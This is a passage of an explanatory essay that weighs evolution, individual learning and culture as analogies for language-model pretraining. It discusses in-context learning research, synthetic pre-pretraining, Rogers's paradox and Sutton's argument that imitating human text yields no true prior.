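Sutton's view is compatible with animals being born with some knowledge or abilities. In his interview with Patel, he argued that animals learn through two basic processes. They learn to predict what tends to follow what, and they learn by trial and error to control what happens. He thinks infants mostly experiment, and that imitation is secondary. According to *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of the interview, he also thinks that understanding a squirrel's intelligence would take researchers almost all the way to human-level AI.

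Some of the biological evidence supports him. The genome is too small to specify a mammal's brain in detail, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, as expected if evolution reuses a general-purpose circuit. Many of the most striking innate skills, like the newborn zebra's, belong to animals that must function almost immediately after birth. Humans may spend longer learning than any other animal, so these skills are weak evidence about how people come to do mathematics.

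Like Sutton, Zador believes that animal intelligence is the hard part, and that human intelligence may be only a small step beyond a mouse's. But he attributes most animal behaviour to evolution, while Sutton emphasizes what each animal learns for itself.

Sutton could accept that much of what animals know is innate and still object to the comparison with pretraining. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm that works over generations, with the number of offspring as its reward. There are no examples of correct behaviour for it to copy. Genes spread because of what happened to the animals that carried them. Even an animal's innate knowledge therefore comes from the consequences of action, whereas a base model's knowledge comes from predicting what people wrote.

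## What pretraining gives a model

A base model learns only by predicting text, but it may learn more than facts. Karpathy replied to Patel that it also learns procedures for solving problems and adapting to new input. For example, working out the rules of an invented card game from a few sample hands requires a procedure, because no document contains the answer.

Patel had objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. But he also suggested a possible answer, which is that pretraining may teach a network how to learn. Researchers call this meta-learning. Pretraining would then be an outer loop, like evolution, and the inner loop would be in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or feedback in its input without changing its weights.

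### How in-context learning arises

Suppose a user gives OpenAI's GPT-3 the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The model assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word, although OpenAI never explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the consistent pattern within each document. A short biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, while a recipe follows another pattern. A network that identifies the kind of document early will predict the rest better, so pretraining strengthens this skill. The same skill lets the network identify what a list of examples has in common.

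Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept, written θ. For a finite set of concepts, the model's prediction is:

p(output | prompt) = Σ_θ p(output | prompt, θ) · p(θ | prompt)

The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts from pretraining, each counted in proportion to its probability given the prompt. Suppose the concept "name, then nationality" starts out a thousand times less probable than "name, then occupation", but each example is ten times more probable under the nationality concept. After three examples the two concepts are equally probable, and after six the nationality concept is a thousand times more probable. The model then predicts a nationality instead of an occupation, without any change to its weights.

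A list of examples is an unusual document, since few web pages jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example provides enough evidence to outweigh the odd format. Their proof assumes that a simple random process generated the training documents, that the network has learned that process's probabilities exactly, and that the concept in the prompt is one of those behind the documents. If in-context learning always works this way, it only selects among tasks the model learned in pretraining, and much of Patel's objection still stands.

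### Tasks outside the training data

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether a network can go beyond the tasks it was trained on. They used linear regression, where a researcher can calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 inputs x, each also a list of eight numbers, and has to predict the target for each one from the earlier examples:

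y = w · x + noise

The researchers varied how many different values of w appeared in training and compared the network with two ideal strategies. One averages only the values of w from training, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The other, ridge regression, estimates w directly from the examples and so works for values that never appeared in training.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks brought it closer still to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally. On the training tasks, it did slightly worse than the first strategy would have.

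A limited but varied set of tasks can therefore teach a network a general method. But the new tasks were still linear regressions on eight numbers, so the experiment shows only that the network can learn new problems of the same kind.

### Gradient descent inside a network

One candidate for the method is gradient descent, which developers also use to train networks. It changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can reproduce one such step.

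Take a linear model that predicts y as Wx, starts with W = 0 and has N examples. After one step of size η on the squared error, its prediction for a new input is:

ŷ = (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can compute this sum. It computes xᵢ · x_new for each example, then adds up the examples' y values weighted by these products. For instance, if the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule y = 2x.

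The researchers then trained a simplified attention layer on regression tasks without specifying a method. Its weights matched their construction, apart from differences in scale that cancel out, and it made the same errors as gradient descent. Deeper networks learned to outperform plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares transformers to second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error and need fewer steps. When Patel said that in-context learning is not gradient descent, Karpathy recalled a result of this kind and said it might run a small gradient-descent loop internally, but added that nobody knows.

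### Disputes about real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these experiments trained networks only on regression, and such networks may run gradient descent even if a model trained on ordinary text does not. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMa-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse. A language model's answers also depend on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a batch gives the same result in any order. That argument alone does not rule out a method that takes the examples one at a time. But when Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, the two changed the model's output in different ways, and they concluded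 that equivalence between the two remains an open hypothesis.

The Bayesian account is also disputed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it from toy settings to large practical models, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models break a rule that Bayesian learners must obey when the order of the data carries no information. The rule is that a learner cannot expect its next prediction to be, on average, higher or lower than its present one.

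In-context learning may involve more than one mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes two separate circuits, one that gathers statistics from the input and one that recognizes which task the input belongs to.

There is more agreement that models can learn new material from their input, but only to a limited extent. *CL-bench* (2026) tests them on material such as fictional legal systems and laws hidden in experimental data. Models solved some of these tasks, which *CL-bench* presents as evidence of a "nascent capacity" for instant learning. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often form an internal representation of new material but cannot use it to solve a further task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did better than openly available models but did not fully solve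 the problem.

Pretraining gives a model some ability to learn, which answers part of Patel's objection. But it does not give the model an animal's ability to retain what it learns, because the adaptation disappears once the input is gone.

### Memory in the weights and in context

Patel asked why in-context learning feels more intelligent than pretraining if both might use something like gradient descent. He suggested that the difference might lie in how much a model stores per token. His example was the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, this gives:

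70 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bits ÷ (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

For each token in its input, the same model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that its attention layers use when processing later tokens. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes per token

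That is about 35 million times as much storage per token. Karpathy agreed that the difference was relevant. He compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the stored keys and values to working memory. He said a model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its input.

However, the ratio compares storage space, not the amount learned. Llama 3 chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, so a token carries at most 17 bits of information. Most of the 320 kilobytes therefore holds information that was already in the weights or the other tokens, in a form that is quick to use. The 0.07 bits is an average, and a model can still memorize particular passages word for word. But the weights cannot hold anything close to the full training text, so the network has to keep patterns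 that apply to many passages. The genome has a similar but far tighter limit.

### The cognitive core

Pretraining gives a model both knowledge and procedures for thinking, solving problems and running experiments. Karpathy proposes removing much of the knowledge and keeping the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core. The model would then look up most facts when it needed them.

His reason is that he suspects stored knowledge keeps a model close to what it has seen in training. He says a model can recite a random string of characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He considers people's poor memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns.

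Karpathy also blames the data. He says a random document from a pretraining set is mostly junk, so developers need very large models to compress the data, and most of that capacity goes to memory. He would use existing models to select better text and then train a small model to imitate a larger one. He guesses that in 20 years a core with a billion weights could hold a productive conversation. Patel thinks it might be smaller still, but Karpathy replies that a model needs some basic knowledge to think without constantly looking things up.

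Progress in small models gives the proposal some support. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, notes that GPT-3, with about 175 billion weights, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A later Google model with 3 billion weights scored about 65%. Because the test covers both, the result does not show that developers can remove knowledge and leave reasoning intact.

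Goedecke doubts that they can. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples and only later apply it more generally, so removing the examples from a model might also remove the method. Reasoning itself might also need many weights. Goedecke cites research by Anthropic in which a small model represented "dog", while a larger one also had recognizable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet".

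### Training first on non-human data

If procedures can exist without much knowledge, a network might learn some of them from data that contains no human knowledge. Several groups have tested this by adding a short stage of training on computer-generated sequences before the usual pretraining on text. Most call this stage pre-pretraining.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists and balanced brackets. In one experiment, a very small transformer had to read 30 pairs of symbols and recall which symbol was paired with a given one. It scored 10% when trained on this task alone and 98% when first trained on brackets. The order of the symbols was essential, because training on shuffled versions of the most helpful sequences brought no benefit. In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights,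 a brief first stage of this kind let the network reach the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) chose data that would force a model to learn in context. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the same rule. Their grid was 12 by 12, each cell had one of ten states, and a cell's next state depended on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The rule was a small neural network with random weights. Each sequence used a new rule, so the model couldn't rely on memorized rules and had to work out each one from the earlier grids to predict the next. Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Peter Bloem, who found that data from random neural networks can speed up later training.

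Models with between 400 million and 3 billion weights trained first on 164 million tokens of automata, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage lowered their final perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by up to 6% in the main experiments, and they learned up to 1.6 times as fast. The automata even worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of human text. The share of school mathematics problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose only slightly, from 36.6% to 37.9%.

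To find out which part of the network was responsible for the benefit, the researchers reset some of the weights before training on text. Resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Training on automata had also produced many attention heads that act like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Researchers consider induction heads important for in-context learning.

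The size of the benefit is in doubt. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the automata experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. But using smaller random numbers to represent each token at the start of training improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the automata then made no difference. In further experiments, where every model had the same total computing, models trained partly on brackets, automata or other artificial data never predicted text better than models trained only on text, even when that meant rereading the same 100 million tokens. Models also began to lose their skill at the artificial data as soon as they switched to text.

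Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found a more lasting benefit in models with up to 7 billion weights. Training first on brackets raised the average score on ten tests of general ability by 1.3 percentage points at 3 billion weights and by 0.6 at 7 billion. An equally long first stage on ordinary text had little effect. In one comparison, a model that started with brackets scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens of text, while one that hadn't scored 62.0% after 84 billion.

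Stern and colleagues mainly measured text prediction, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured test scores, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, the factor that removed the benefit in the automata experiment, and they ran most of their configurations only once. The advantage is small in both sets of results.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models got better at retrieving items from far back in the input, a skill that brackets and automata both exercise. They found no consistent improvement in grammar, although earlier researchers thought that brackets taught a network something like grammar. Removing duplicates from a list does not require finding a particular earlier item. A first stage of training on that task lowered scores by 7.2 points, but Jiang and colleagues had found it useful in smaller models.

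Part of a useful prior, the ability to find and reuse earlier information, can therefore come from brackets or grids instead of human text, though people still chose the programs that generated them. These experiments do not replace the rest of what human text provides. The benefit of brackets almost vanished when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the later training and left only code and mathematics. A model trained only on automata could not read a mathematics problem, so RL on such problems would run into the cold start again.

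Artificial data may matter more when a model has little text to learn from. Stern and colleagues also added the first stage without reducing the computing used for the text stage. Brackets and automata then helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from. This was true even with the better starting weights. The benefit disappeared when models were trained on a billion tokens of text.

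## Which comparison fits: evolution, a lifetime of learning, or culture

RL starts from a base model, as an animal's learning starts from what evolution gave it. But the network also learns during pretraining, as an animal does during its life, and it learns from what people have already found out, as a student does. The comparison we choose affects what we should expect from the model after pretraining. If a base model resembles a newborn animal, most of its learning is still to come. If it resembles an adult, its main defect is that it has stopped learning. If it resembles a library, it may contain many of other people's discoveries but be unable to make its own.

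| | Evolution | One lifetime | Culture | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the process improves | Number of surviving offspring | Reward, and predictions about the world | No single quantity; people keep and copy what seems to work | Prediction of the next token |
| What the next learner receives | Genes | Nothing directly | Skills, tools, stories and writing | Weights, as the starting point for RL |
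| How much gets through | About 750 megabytes in humans | Nothing directly | Some fraction of what each generation learns | About 140 gigabytes for the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights |
| What happens to the learner | It dies, and its learning dies with it | It keeps its learning until death | It dies, but others keep part of its learning | The same weights go on to the next update |

### Learners that die and weights that persist

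When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Humans keep some of what they learn through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives this way, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The calculation treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which Pope thinks probably understates the brain's advantage.

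Pope was arguing against a forecast that AI would suddenly leap in ability as humans did, but his point also applies to pretraining. Developers train one large network, and each update starts from the weights the last one left. They do not train billions of short-lived networks, delete each one and keep a small change to the design. Researchers have tried methods with separate outer and inner loops. Pope cites one that spent 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner loop, and a later study that removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

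On this criterion, pretraining is more like one long life than a succession of short ones. However, the weights usually persist only while a single model is being trained, since developers train each new model from scratch, as Pope grants. A released model in use is closer to an animal in evolution, because what it learns in a conversation is lost unless someone else records it.

The amount of computation involved also favours the comparison with a lifetime. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation each biological process had taken, as a way to forecast when developers could afford very powerful AI. Her lifetime anchor was the computation a human brain does while growing up:

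10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Her evolution anchor covered the nervous systems of all the animals that lived during the evolution of humans, and came to about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times as many. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For the Llama 3 model in the table, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

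6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about six times the lifetime anchor and less than a ten-quadrillionth of the evolution anchor. Cotra's forecasts are now out of date, and her anchors rest on guesses about how much computation a neuron does. But even if either anchor were wrong by a factor of a thousand, pretraining would still be far closer to the lifetime anchor.

The inputs are much less similar. If a person learns from about 100 million tokens of language, Llama 3 learned from 150,000 times as much. A person also spends years seeing, touching and acting on things that text can only describe.

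### Engineers in the place of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Steven Byrnes rejects the evolutionary comparison for a different reason. He says the comparison requires three things: an outer algorithm has to search for an inner one, the outer algorithm has to do most of the design work, and the inner algorithm has to be intelligent on its own once the search is over. Evolution meets all three conditions. It meets the third because people can think without waiting for natural selection to change their genes. Byrnes doubts that developers will build human-level AI this way.

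He prefers to compare the genome to the program code that engineers write. Training then corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained network to an adult. On this view, engineers play the role of evolution, and an AI system's architecture and learning rule are its equivalent of innate structure.

Byrnes's main argument is that automated search is poorly suited to designing learning algorithms. Search works well for programs that run quickly but are too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, tend to rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run. If each candidate needed months to acquire common sense before anyone could judge it, the search would produce too few results to design something new. Engineers would do better to inspect each result and think about how to improve it. They approached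 flight this way, studying birds and aerodynamics instead of simulating the evolution of wings.

A base model does not fit this argument neatly, because training has produced a kind of learning algorithm inside it, in-context learning. Byrnes considers a case like this, in which the outer algorithm builds a system that already knows a great deal and can keep extending its knowledge without limit or further help. He thinks GPT-3 partly fits this description, but he knows of no precedent in nature, since he thinks animals are born with instincts and not with a connected body of knowledge.

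He gives two reasons for doubt. First, acquiring knowledge competes with learning how to learn. A model that already understands biology gains less from learning how to learn from a biology textbook. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to store what the textbook contains. Second, developers would have to solve the problem of learning twice, once in the training algorithm and once inside the model. He expected them to give up on learning inside the model and keep the training algorithm running while people used the system, as happens in a brain.

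The first doubt now looks weaker. Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments showed that a network learns a general method when its training tasks are too many and varied to memorize. The second doubt has held up better, because what a model learns in context still does not last. RL after pretraining partly matches what Byrnes expected, because an algorithm written by people keeps changing the weights in response to experience, but this training usually stops before the model is released.

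### Skills that nobody could work out alone

The cultural comparison rests on how much people depend on one another's discoveries. In the interview with Sutton, Patel summarized the view of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose example is seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it is safe to eat. No one could work out the whole procedure alone. Many generations discovered it piece by piece, so a young hunter has to begin by imitating the elders and may later add a small improvement.

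*Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes, retells a case that Henrich and the anthropologist Richard McElreath used in 2003. In 1860 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills set out to cross Australia. When food ran short, they ate flour made from nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal Australians ate safely. Unless it is properly prepared, nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and according to the notes, both men seem to have died of the resulting deficiency. They were intelligent adults with a strong incentive to learn, but they did not learn from experience which preparation step they had missed.

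In such cases culture does what pretraining is claimed to do, which is to let a learner start from something that works when trial and error would take too long or kill the learner first. Patel argues that learning from culture is closer to imitation than to RL from scratch, since no one invents their own language or legal system. But an apprentice sees the work, tries it and eats the result, while a base model gets a written account that may leave out whatever the writer took for granted.

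Sutton told Patel that he agreed with Henrich's account, but considered culture a small addition to prediction and trial and error. Humans are animals first, he said, and what they share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart. He therefore thinks that understanding a squirrel would come close to understanding human intelligence. Squirrels learn all about their world without school, and he sees language as only a thin layer on top of that kind of learning. Patel replied that no other animal has gone to the Moon or made semiconductors, so an account of those achievements has to explain what makes humans different.

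Sutton is asking which part of intelligence is hardest to build, while Patel is asking what allowed people to achieve so much. A squirrel's learning ability could be the hard part, and a squirrel-like learner could still need human culture to reach modern mathematics in any practical amount of time. The squirrel argument is therefore a reason to study how animals learn, but it does not show that human data is a bad starting point.

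### Whether children imitate

Sutton went further and denied that children learn by imitation, at least in the first months of life. He sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He allowed that an infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but said it gets no example of the muscle movements that produce it. He concluded that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning.

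The evidence on newborns is disputed, and Sutton may turn out to be right about them. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out a tongue or opened a mouth. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants several times between one and nine weeks of age. The infants stuck out their tongues about as often after seeing other gestures, which suggests general excitement instead of copying. Meltzoff and other researchers replied that the study's design hid the effect and that its data showed imitation of the tongue gesture.

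His argument is weaker for older children. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included useless steps, such as poking a stick into a hole in the top. When the box was opaque, both groups tended to copy everything. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless steps, but the children kept copying them.

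Psychologists call this overimitation. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, suggest that it helps people pass on complicated skills accurately. It would have helped Burke and Wills, who could not have known which steps in preparing nardoo mattered. But someone who copies without understanding has no basis for changing the procedure when circumstances change. Yiu and colleagues also cite experiments in which children who wanted to learn a skill did not copy the demonstrator's mistakes and failed attempts.

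Other animals also learn from one another. In *Conservatism and “copy-if-better” in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Van Leeuwen and Call (2016) describe social learning as an alternative to slow and risky exploration. Their definition covers any learning influenced by another animal or its products, so it includes an animal going to a tree because others feed there, even if it copies none of their movements. Sutton's claim is easier to defend if imitation means copying the action itself.

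His view that trial and error is more basic also has support. Researchers have described at least 26 rules that people use in social learning, such as copying the majority or copying the successful, and have usually treated them as separate and specialized. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one general mechanism for learning from reward can explain key parts of this collection. People may learn whom to copy from how well copying has worked for them.

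Sutton's point about muscle movements also shows how pretraining differs from a child's learning. A child who hears a word knows what sound to aim for but has to find the movements by practice. A language model is shown the action itself, because it outputs the same kind of tokens it reads. Pretraining is therefore a purer form of imitation than almost anything a child does.

### Imitators and innovators

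Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, has turned the cultural comparison into an argument about what language models are. Yiu and colleagues describe them as a new way for people to access what others know, like writing, print and libraries. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) adds markets and bureaucracies to the comparison. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but no one would call it an intelligent agent. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of that paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes the process of transmission itself, and says models are less like minds than a new form of information retrieval. He and Farrell returned to the thesis in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026).

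The argument depends on a distinction between transmitting beliefs and seeking truth. People perceive the world, act on it, and change their beliefs when the results surprise them. Print and libraries spread those beliefs without testing them, and next-token prediction does not test them either. Farrell and colleagues write that "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", and so conclude that such technologies depend on people who find things out.

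Yiu and colleagues tested this with problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with compasses, but the teapot's round bottom can be used to draw the circle. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-4 scored 76%, while an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 9%. When asked instead which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 scored 83% and the children 88%.

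The results fit the prediction, but they are from 2023, and the gap between the two OpenAI models was already much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the children. Picking one of three objects is also a modest form of innovation. The discoveries AI systems have made since then are a more direct test of whether models can only transmit existing knowledge.

*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that sufficiently strong language models developed a new language while interacting, and that weaker models could then learn it. On this basis it argues that current models already have the foundations for cumulative cultural evolution, in which innovations build up over generations. However, a shared language only has to work among its users, so developing one does not show that models can discover something new about the outside world. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) leaves open whether models would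 preserve the norms and biases of the culture that trained them or combine parts of it in ways that lead to substantial innovation.

### Rogers's paradox

The worry that imitators need innovators has an exact form. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species living in an environment with two possible states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. Innovators find the right behaviour by themselves, at a cost. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation, which costs nothing but may be out of date. With a share p of copiers in the population, the average fitness of each type is:

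innovator: w + b(1 − c)

copier: w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Here w is the fitness of an individual that guesses, b is the benefit of knowing the right behaviour, and c is the share of that benefit an innovator loses in finding it. In each generation, with probability u, a disturbance resets the environment to one of its two states at random. The second formula comes from tracing each copied behaviour back to the innovator who first found it. The more copiers there are, the longer the chain of copying tends to be, and the more likely a disturbance has since made the behaviour worthless.

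Suppose w and b are both 1, c is 0.5 and u is 0.1. An innovator's fitness is then always 1.5.

| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Average fitness of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 8 in 9 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 95% | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first copier does very well, because nearly everyone it could copy has just checked the environment. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common. Average fitness peaks when about 60% of the population copies. But copiers are still doing better than innovators at that point, so their share keeps growing until it reaches eight in nine. The two types then do equally well, and average fitness is back at 1.5, the same as before anyone copied. If everyone copied, no one would be checking the environment, and the species would do no better than by guessing.

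Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a similar simulation. Each of 1,000 agents could learn alone, copy another agent, or learn without penalty from an AI that reproduced the average of the whole population. In the long run, the population did no better than one in which everyone learned alone. Giving learning from the AI a smaller penalty than copying another agent, or making it more reliable, did not help either.

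That result depends on what the simulated AI can do. It mirrors the population and never tests anything itself, so it can't add new information. A base model is similar, but a model that also learns by RL from a verifier is different because its successful attempts provide information that may not have been in the text.

We can also learn little from Rogers's model about how capable a single copier can become. It describes a population in which natural selection sets the number of copiers, a rule that doesn't bind AI developers. But the model's result arises because copied knowledge loses value in a changing world unless someone keeps checking it, and that also applies to AI.

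### How copying can raise the average

Rogers took human culture to be obviously beneficial and listed features of it that his model left out. For instance, his copiers do not seek out successful individuals and never improve what they copy. Later researchers added such features one at a time.

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a computer tournament between simulated agents. Each agent had 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round an agent could try out a new behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew, and only the last earned a payoff. Observation was unreliable. Agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to reproduce.

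Among the 104 entries, those that did more of their learning by observation tended to score higher, even though innovating took no more time than copying. Most theory at the time had predicted that the best strategy would mix the two. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. Copying worked well because the other agents had already done some of the selection. They usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so an observer seldom saw the ones they had tried and rejected. Copying errors also introduced some behaviours that no one had chosen to try.

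Human text has gone through some of the same selection, since mathematicians usually leave their failed attempts out of published proofs. But the agents in the tournament could see roughly how well a behaviour worked, while most text includes no such measure. Selection also creates a problem for RL, because a model trained mainly on finished proofs gets few examples of people noticing mistakes and recovering from them. These are among the habits that helped Llama improve in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments.

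Selection among behaviours can also happen through survival, when individuals with the wrong behaviour are more likely to die. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, added age groups to Rogers's model and found that the paradox remained. But when the right behaviour also helped individuals survive, older ones were more likely to have it, and the young could copy them. In one comparison, individuals learning alone found the right behaviour only half the time, but copying and selection together spread it to the whole population if the environment did not change again.

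The most relevant change for AI is to let the same individual copy first and experiment afterwards. *Does Culture Evolve?* describes Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda's model of this strategy, which they called critical social learning. The learner copies someone and turns to trial and error only if the result is unsatisfactory. With the values in the course notes, trial and error works half the time and reduces the payoff by 0.2, so the average payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The first critical learner in a population of individual learners gets about 0.6. The paradox disappears because when everyone uses the strategy, there are more correct behaviours to copy and each learner gets about 0.85.

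A base model trained further with RL learns in the same order, first by imitation and then by trial and error. Like a critical learner, it also needs a way to tell when a copied behaviour has failed, which the verifier provides in RL.

People often innovate by copying existing work and changing part of it. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests in which everyone could see and reuse earlier entries. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's code. Contestants copied and innovated in the same entry, so a system that depends heavily on imitation can still contribute something new.

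### The fit of each comparison

Evolution is the best comparison for pretraining's role as a substitute, because both come before learning from reward and make early success more likely. But it is a poor guide to how pretraining works. Evolution selects organisms by the consequences of their traits, individual learners die, and very little information passes to the next generation. Pretraining has none of these features, and it can give a model detailed knowledge that no animal could inherit.

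A lifetime of learning is a better match for pretraining in mechanism, since one network builds on its own earlier updates, and in amount of computation. But unlike a network in pretraining, an animal influences what it learns from, and it keeps learning as an adult.

Culture best describes where a base model's knowledge comes from, and it explains how that knowledge could be valuable even though the model has tested none of it. But the model differs from a human learner. As Patel points out, evolution used something like RL to produce an agent that learns from reward and can choose when to imitate, whereas developers began with imitation and added RL afterwards. A child who copies an adult already has goals, a body and some experience of the world, and uses them to decide whom to copy and what to leave out. A network in pretraining has no such basis for choosing, so it learns to predict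 the mistakes in its data along with everything else.

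## Whether imitation of humans yields a real prior

Sutton's objection to pretraining goes beyond the mistakes in human text. He denies that imitating people produces a prior at all.

### Sutton's argument

In his interview with Patel, Sutton argued roughly as follows:

1. A prior is a first belief about some truth, so there has to be a truth that later experience can reveal.
2. For an action, the truth is whether it helps to achieve a goal, which the reward measures in RL. For a prediction, the truth is what happens next.
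3. Next-token prediction provides neither. The model has no goal that would make one output better than another, and it does not find out what follows from its outputs.
4. Therefore, what a model gains from next-token prediction is not a prior.

Sutton has long insisted on such tests. In an older essay, *Self Verification, The Key to AI*, he argued that a system can hold knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. He has used chairs as an example. A program that labels photographs needs someone to tell it which objects are chairs, but a robot that can try to sit down and measure the result can correct its own idea of a chair.

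The argument does not rule out all human knowledge. Sutton told Patel that in RL, people can supply prior knowledge about what to do, because the reward provides a way to check it. He also treated mathematics as a special case, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and working out the consequences of assumptions is mostly computation. In the physical world, he said, a system has to learn the consequences of its actions.

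### Predicting people and predicting events

Sutton distinguishes between predicting what a person would say and predicting what will happen. Suppose every writer in a model's training text believed that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. If a character in a story dropped a large and a small iron ball together, the best prediction of the text would be that the large one lands first. In a real drop from a rooftop, they would land almost together. Further training on the same text would make the model better at predicting what the writers would say without improving its predictions of how the balls would fall.

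Predicting what people write overlaps with predicting what happens in the world, because people record much of what happens. Pretraining text includes laboratory measurements, weather reports and the output of computer programs, and a network that predicts the next line of a program's output is predicting what a computer did. But the network learns only about events that someone chose to record, and it never learns what its own actions would have caused.

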